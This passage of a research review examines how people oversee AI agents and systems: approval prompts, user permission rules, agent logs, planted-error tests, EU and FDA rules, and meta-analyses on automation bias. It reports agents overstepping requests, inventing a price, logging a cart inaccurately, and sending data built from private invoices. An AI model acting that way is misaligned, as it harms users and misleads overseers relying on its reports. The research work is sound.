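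Zhong and colleagues would remove most prompts. In their system, the agent works normally, but its changes to files remain provisional. At the end, the user sees a list of files that the agent changed, added or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The system interrupts only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage itself. In the other three, the damage remained in the provisional changes, where a user could still reject it. This protects the user only if she reads the list carefully, but she has just one list to review, and it shows the effects of the agent's actions.

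### Stating the consequence

Sometimes a command is fully readable but still doesn't give the user enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices that the user wanted to keep private.

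Their proposed prompt follows four principles:

- It repeats the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact action from a separate log, not from the agent's own description.
- It states the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."
- It links each statement to the logged events behind it and marks any gaps in the evidence.

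The user has to compare the action's effect with the restriction, because the prompt doesn't label the action as a violation. Hossain and colleagues tested this prompt in a study of 80 volunteers, with 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
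|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two designs contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of stating the consequence. After adjustment, stating the consequence was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the consequence may therefore help, but this experiment can't establish that it does. It showed no sign of helping with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

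The tradeoff would be different in ordinary use, where few requests are unsafe. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe and people responded as they did in the experiment, those shown the consequence prompt would refuse 31 more unsafe requests than those shown the short description. They would also refuse about 580 more legitimate requests and spend roughly 47 more hours reading. That might be worthwhile for sending files outside a company but not for every edit to a test file. People who saw an unsafe request only once in 100 prompts would probably not stay as alert as the volunteers, who saw one in every two.

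An overseer who relies on a consequence statement is also trusting the software that wrote it. If that software misses a step, the prompt will make a dangerous action look safe. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

### Letting users write the rules

Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do. Ting Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them, including all seven that overstepped. A third group first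 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest oversteps, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those who saw only referred actions. Only the difference from the group that decided on every action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. They then approved two thirds of the oversteps they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action.

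It is unclear why writing rules made people more permissive. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

The second group saw ten prompts instead of 18, and 70% of them deserved a refusal instead of 39%, but these changes did not make people stricter. The session was short, so approval fatigue may not have had time to build up. All three groups saw plain descriptions of each action, without any code, and still approved many oversteps. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome.

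### Reviewing the agent's record of its work

An overseer can use the agent's record of what it did to check the result afterwards, instead of approving each step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach run at Microsoft, each with 12 participants from a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks on websites and records its reasoning, actions and screenshots.

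In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and made one up. Only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items being added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart on the screen contained two.

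The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a paragraph explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist showed which of the task's requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks could account for the differences.

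Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. The flowchart showed the part of the work that looked fine but left out the part that had gone wrong. A sensible process is some evidence of a right answer, but an agent can choose the right website and still misread the price.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

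| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the redesign. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two more correct answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, a medium-sized effect (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, or about two thirds of a standard deviation), but with so few people this could be due to chance. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error was a larger effect (*g* = 0.85), and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

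The check marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green check mark that matched the false record. Participants could also open a browser and redo the task, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays, but several said they would not do this in everyday life.

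### Testing whether the overseer is still paying attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays will not be enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's work all day get less practice at doing the work themselves, so they get worse at recognising mistakes. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that agents trained on tired users' approvals will learn to produce work that is easy to skim.

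Their paper makes a case for action and reports no experiment of its own. It proposes, among other measures:

- having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- grouping related actions so that overseers can review them together
- tracking whether people spend less time on each review, or disagree with the agent less often, as a session goes on
- scheduling breaks, and rotating people between tasks with and without AI
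- choosing overseers who do not benefit from approval

The last of these would rule out most current practice, since a developer who approves her own agent's commands usually wants the task finished.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. There is little evidence of adaptation so far. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, and a third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful. But neither study followed people for long enough to show whether they eventually adapt. Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people need attention and skill to use an explanation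 at all, and the Microsoft results support this.

Their most direct proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's study did this once per tester, which shows that a company can do it safely by changing only the text of a prompt. Planted errors might also make overseers more attentive. If one real command in 1,000 is dangerous and the employer plants ten more, a developer has about 11 times as many dangerous commands to find. Checking is then more worthwhile for her if the employer rewards her for finding them.

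Judging one person takes many planted errors, however. Suppose a company wants to tell an overseer who catches 17% of dangerous commands from one who catches 5%, the early and late rates in Anthropic's study. Out of 20 planted errors, the worse overseer would catch one on average, but the better one would catch one or none about an eighth of the time by chance. Pooling a whole team's results would give a reliable figure much sooner. It would also ease a concern Mitchell and colleagues raise, that employers could use this kind of monitoring to judge individual performance. They also warn that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better. An overseer who learns what planted errors look like could catch all of them and still approve real errors.

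## What European and American rules ask of the human check

The measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as planting errors to test overseers, are voluntary. But some laws in the European Union and the United States rely on a person reading an AI's output critically. The EU's AI Act will require some systems to allow effective human oversight. In the US, some medical software is not regulated as a medical device if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

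### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its use, for example in education, credit scoring or asylum cases. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a company sells a diagnostic system to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

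Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as of July 2026, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
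- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, an extra rule requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. In Skitka's flight simulator, a second crew member made no measurable difference. Separate checks might work better, but they would help less if the same lookalikes fool both people.

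The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Automation bias appears only in the provider's duties under the Act. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and training. A hospital could buy a well-designed system and then give each radiologist too many scans to check properly. They think it plausible to read the deployer's duty to provide training and support as covering automation bias too, but this is not explicit in the Act.

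### When the duties apply

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The EU delayed it mainly because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

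The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but the article will not cover every high-risk system even after those dates. If a company sells the first copy of a diagnostic system in July 2028 and never significantly changes the design, the company can keep selling new copies to private hospitals without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products if other EU product law protects people at least as well.

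The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The change may have little effect on whether staff catch errors, since 20 hours of training did not prevent overreliance among the physicians Qazi and colleagues studied.

### The FDA's guidance on clinical software

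The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded from this category some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which software is excluded. The agency issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

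Software must meet four criteria to stay outside device regulation:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
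4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Under the first criterion, AI for reading mammograms or chest X-rays remains a device, however well its output is explained. If software satisfies the other three criteria, the fourth determines whether the developer must meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to show the basis for their software's recommendations.

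In the full guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that developers explain that basis by stating the software's purpose and inputs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was built on, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should give relevant facts about the patient and point out anything unknown, such as a missing test result.

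Most of this information is the same for every patient, so it can help a doctor decide whether to use the software at all but not which recommendations to doubt. The facts about the individual patient are more useful for catching errors. In one of the FDA's examples, software for patients with kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a treatment guideline and whether any expected information is missing. A doctor who knows about a recent test that is missing from the software's data would have a specific reason to question its advice.

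In another example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The developer discloses having trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software still counts as a device, because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, describe the data in enough detail, or identify the variables that most influenced each recommendation.

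#### Time-critical decisions

The FDA defines automation bias much as Mosier and Skitka did, and says it increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, even if it shows the full basis for its recommendations.

Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), illustrate the difference in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure can avoid device regulation. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it is a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device. The chest-pain system that misled the junior doctor would presumably be one too, since she used it in an emergency.

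The FDA's claim about urgency is stronger than the evidence supports, because experiments have found mixed effects of time pressure on reliance. But the rule doesn't depend on that claim, since a doctor who has no time to read the basis for a recommendation can't use it to catch an error. A bigger practical problem is that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out.

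#### Lists and single answers

The FDA interprets the third criterion as favouring lists of options, which may be ranked. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment fails this criterion, although the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA seems to assume that several options leave more room for the doctor's judgment.

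Spitzer and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that ranked lists are the safer format. Radiologists accepted a much larger share of the AI's wrong first choices when they saw a ranked list than when they saw a single diagnosis, although the comparison was somewhat unfair to lists.

### Being aware, being able to review, and catching errors

The European rule assumes that overseers who know about automation bias will resist it better. Skitka's experiments provide some support for this, since students who had learned about both kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions. However, they still followed more than two in five, and the training did not help them notice unannounced events.

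The American rule rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so when it matters. But the intensive care doctors in the eye-tracking study did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe. The FDA lists drug interaction alerts among the software that can qualify for the exemption. Doctors at Bayview could open the details of each alert, but they overrode nearly all of them. The FDA warns developers against overloading clinicians with information, but it does not generally require evidence that clinicians use the information or catch errors with it, saying only that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases".

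Under American law, whether software qualifies also depends on what its developer *intends* clinicians to do. Software designed for independent review can qualify even if most users accept every recommendation without reading further.

The European wording leaves more room for a stricter reading. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat awareness as simply notifying users, perhaps with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, which a measure that leaves the bias unchanged does not provide. On their reading, providers would have to check whether their measures work. Regulators and courts have not yet settled this.

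### Objections to the rules

In a broader criticism, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 such policies and finds that people are unable to do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. This helps governments justify faulty algorithms and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

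The first claim is too strong if it means that human checks never work. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment rejected about 70% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning. But Green's second claim holds as long as overseers catch far fewer errors than a policy assumes. An agency that counts on a reviewer to stop most errors may buy a less accurate system or skip other safeguards. If the reviewer catches only one error in five, the public could be worse off than if the agency had never relied on her.

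Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and to support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. Agencies would then need the public to review and approve their case through a democratic process.

Laux and Ruschemeier object mostly to details of the AI Act. One is an exemption for some systems whose use would otherwise make them high-risk. A provider can decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias can affect that review. In the heart-sound trial, doctors often abandoned a correct first classification after seeing the AI's answer.

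They also worry that a provider could reduce overreliance by making overseers doubt everything, and people would then lose the benefit of correct advice. The Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

Proving a violation would be difficult as well. One bad approval doesn't show automation bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told about the bias or look for suspiciously fast decisions in the records. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer either. In their example, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that the provider set as its own standard of fairness, but an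 overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. (With so few candidates, one more woman would have made the rates equal.)

European data protection law comes closer to addressing rubber-stamping. In a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a decision can count as automated if an automated score was decisive, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. The court's approach depends on how much the score influenced the decision in practice, which outsiders can rarely prove.

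### The case for keeping them

These objections are reasons to make the rules more demanding, but they don't show that having no rules would be better. Without Article 14, a provider could sell a high-risk system that gives overseers no practical way to stop it. Without Article 26, a deployer could assign oversight to someone with no authority to disagree. The rules also make particular organisations responsible for providing these means and this authority, which could affect overseers' behaviour. In Skitka's study, students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility made more errors, although this correlation doesn't show that assigning responsibility would reduce errors.

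Standards could make the AI Act's general wording more specific. Regulators presume that a system complies with a requirement of the Act if it meets the corresponding harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that these standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers would then have to keep up with new findings without lawmakers having to amend the Act each time. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry may have too much influence over the standards.

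The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. So there is still time to include a test of whether overseers catch errors.

### What a required test could look like

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers to find this too costly to require for every high-risk system. A test might work as follows:

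1. The provider collects real errors that its system made during validation, along with correct outputs. Independent experts establish the right answers.
2. People like the intended overseers review a mixture of both, using the real interface at a realistic pace.
3. The provider reports the share of wrong outputs they caught and the share of right outputs they rejected.
4. The deployer repeats a smaller version with its own staff, and then plants occasional errors during normal use.

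Both shares matter, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. The standard could set a limit for each in advance, based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It could also require a comparison group without AI, to show whether the system and its overseer together make fewer mistakes than a person alone.

The cost depends mainly on how rare errors are. Suppose the standard requires overseers to catch more than half of all errors, and they really catch 60%. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at the usual 5% significance level, the provider needs about 150 judgments of wrong outputs. If each review takes two minutes, the total time is:

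| Share of outputs in the test that are wrong | Reviews needed | Overseers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 750 | 25 hours |
| 5% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1% | 15,000 | 500 hours |

These figures are minimums, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so a careful test would need more judgments. Even so, a hundred hours of radiologists' time is a modest expense for a company selling to many hospitals. Including more errors than occur in practice makes the test cheaper but less realistic, since people who see an error in every fifth case may stay more alert than they would at work.

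If a system's overseers failed the test, the provider could lose the right to count human review as a safeguard without the system being banned. The provider would then have to reduce the risk in another way, such as by making the system more accurate or adding an automated check. This would address Green's worry about false security.

European standards bodies could write such a test into the standard for Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The FDA could recommend one now, but its guidance is not binding. Congress might have to change the law to make the exemption depend on test results, since it now depends on what the software is intended to do. Neither the standards bodies nor the FDA could easily apply the test to decisions without an agreed right answer, such as whom to interview for a job. For such decisions, a test could include only clear mistakes,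 such as a system rejecting a candidate for lacking a qualification that is on her CV.

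## Pooled results and the limits of the experiments

The experiments described so far used different tasks, people and AI systems, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect. It usually expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

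*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

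Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI that was right 73% of the time helped people identify birds and spot fake hotel reviews. Working alone, people identified 81% of the birds correctly, and with the AI they identified 90%. On the reviews they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to the results.

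Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

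This is a poor result for anyone who adds a human check to raise average accuracy, but a human-AI team can be less accurate on average than the AI and still stop some of its worst errors.

### What explanations add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides the most direct estimate of the effect of explanations, pooling 27 papers on classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation did slightly better than those who saw only the answer (*g* = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16). With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that difference is less than one point.

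Even this average may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from poorly documented randomisation, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and no longer significant. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations based on features, examples and counterfactuals.

*AutoAnalysis* seems more favourable to explanations, since it found larger gains over people working alone in experiments that included them (*p* = 0.002). But the comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Explanations could also produce this pattern simply by making people accept more advice from an AI that was better at the task than they were.

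Haag's outcome was accuracy, and a tiny change in accuracy can hide a large change in errors caught. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 3 percentage points and of wrong advice by 8. The change in accuracy is

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.8 percentage points

That is a *g* of 0.08, close to Haag's estimate, yet overseers now miss eight more of every 100 errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model similarly increased reliance, largely on the AI's wrong predictions, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

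Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

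The difference is suggestive, but only 24 results came from conditions with both, and no study randomly assigned feedback. Many real overseers also get little feedback. A radiologist, for example, may not learn for months, if ever, that a scan showed cancer. The experiments without feedback, whose results were discouraging, may better reflect these overseers' work.

### Errors are far more common in experiments

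The AI gave wrong advice on 30% of the main set of mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study and on half of the cases in several other experiments. Researchers plant far more errors than a good system would make so that they have enough to analyse. Sánchez cautions that the mammogram figures do not apply directly to practice.

Rare errors are harder to catch even when an overseer's skill and effort stay the same. Suppose 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones seem off to the overseer. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

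| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that seem off | Right answers that seem off | Chance that an answer that seems off is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

An overseer should usually reject an answer that seems off when 30% of answers are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, her doubts are mistaken about 14 times out of 15, and she will learn from experience to ignore them. She then catches fewer errors, even though she is no lazier or less skilled than before. Looking into each doubt would solve the problem, but only if checking takes little effort.

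In an experiment by Dunning and colleagues (2024), cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, people relied too much on a highly accurate AI and too little on a less accurate one, which gives this reasoning some support. The catch rates in most experiments are therefore probably higher than the same people would achieve with a highly accurate AI. However, errors might stand out more when the AI rarely makes them.

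Experiments in which the AI is often wrong also overstate the benefit of displays that make people cautious. By the estimates in earlier sections, first-person hedges, arguments for both sides and evidence without a recommendation improved accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about 24% to 40% of cases. An experiment in which the AI is wrong in 50% of cases will therefore favour all three.

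### Long series of similar tasks

Participants often judge dozens of cases in a row, and the repetition may make them careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, where 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's profession with an AI's help. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, with one wrong AI answer per block. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while others did one block at a time, at least an hour apart. Half of the conditions included highlighted words as an explanation.

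In the single session, overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last, according to the fitted trend. The time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Participants with short sessions relied on wrong answers at least as much, which suggests that long sessions were not the cause. Overreliance fell slightly over time only among those who had short sessions and no explanations.

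These patterns are uncertain because each condition had about 12 people. Participants also found the repeated sessions annoying, so the short blocks may have been as tiring as a single long block. Zhang and colleagues point out that people might instead come to trust an AI more the longer they use it, no matter how the work is arranged.

A long series of trials is fairly realistic for jobs like screening mammograms or approving a coding agent's commands, but unrealistic for a doctor who consults an AI twice a day.

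### Little at stake

Participants in online experiments lose almost nothing by approving a wrong answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance fell steeply when an AI gave wrong advice about whether two faces matched. The paper acknowledges that participants may have been more willing to agree with the AI because their mistakes had no consequences.

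Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, raised the stakes directly. They asked 302 people to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice that was wrong half the time. Each person worked under three conditions, with eight reviews in each:

- a bonus of 50 cents for every correct answer
- the same bonus, with a loss of 80 cents for every wrong answer
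- the same bonus, but only for correct answers given within 30 seconds

The threat of losing money made people more careful but no better at judging advice. They took 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer to consider the AI's answer, but their accuracy barely changed. Some groups kept slightly fewer of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong, though the threat's effect on this was not significant.

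The 30-second time limit lowered people's accuracy, even though they took only about 20 seconds per review. One person said they "just went with" the AI's decision in the timed reviews.

This does not show that stakes are unimportant in general. People judge these reviews barely better than chance, so extra effort may not help much. In the maze experiments, higher pay did reduce overreliance. Real stakes also include the trouble a person can face for wrongly overruling the AI, which no experiment with small bonuses reproduces.

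### What researchers measure, and in whom

Many studies report only how much people trusted the AI or how often they agreed with it, not how many errors they caught. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers from 2018 onwards that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Only 13 reported overreliance, eight reported underreliance, and ten used relative AI reliance, which makes their results hard to compare. In 20 of the 22, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's, which may itself reduce overreliance.

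Twenty of the papers used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. About half acknowledged that their participants or tasks were a poor match for real decisions. A display that helps crowdworkers catch errors may therefore not help the people who do the job.

Susceptibility to automation bias also varies among people outside medicine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

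If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make some overseers more trusting instead of more careful. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign people to learn about AI, so people with different levels of knowledge may have differed in other ways. Their respondents were also members of the public, and officers trained to identify aircraft might behave differently.

### A study that would avoid these faults

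A better experiment would compare two displays over six weeks of ordinary work. Like the test suggested for the AI Act, it would use the AI's own mistakes, confirmed by experts:

1. The researchers mix the mistakes into the workload at the rate at which the system makes them. A second reviewer checks every decision before it affects anyone.
2. They randomly assign trained overseers to one of the displays. Each overseer reviews 40 cases a day for 30 working days, or 1,200 in all.
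3. The main outcome is the share of wrong answers caught. The researchers also report the share of right answers rejected, the time per case, and any change between the first week and the last.

Experiments should show different overseers different errors, because having a thousand people judge the same four would give a precise result for those four and little information about others.

Suppose the old display lets overseers catch 40% of errors and the new one 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about 170 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group. But one overseer's judgments resemble each other, so they need more than that. If *m* is the number of errors each overseer sees and *r* is the correlation between her judgments, then

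overseers per group = 170 × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*] ÷ *m*

The table assumes a correlation of 0.1.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors each overseer sees | Overseers, both groups | Cases, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 360 | 36 | 43,200 |
| 5% | 60 | 40 | 48,000 |
| 1% | 12 | 60 | 72,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 290 | 348,000 |

At two minutes per case, each overseer would spend 40 hours on the study. The numbers are sensitive to the assumed correlation. If it were 0.3, the study with 5% errors would need 106 overseers instead of 40.

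In a study that lasts for weeks, lowering the error rate from 30% to 5% adds only four overseers to the number needed, because after the first few dozen errors researchers learn little more about the same person from each further one. In a single session of 30 cases, the same change would raise the number needed from 68 to 238. Planting frequent errors therefore reduces the required number of participants mainly in short experiments.

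Errors as rare as one in 1,000 are still hard to study. A hospital could hardly recruit 290 radiologists to compare two displays, but a company whose coding agent has thousands of daily users could run the comparison with a small fraction of them.
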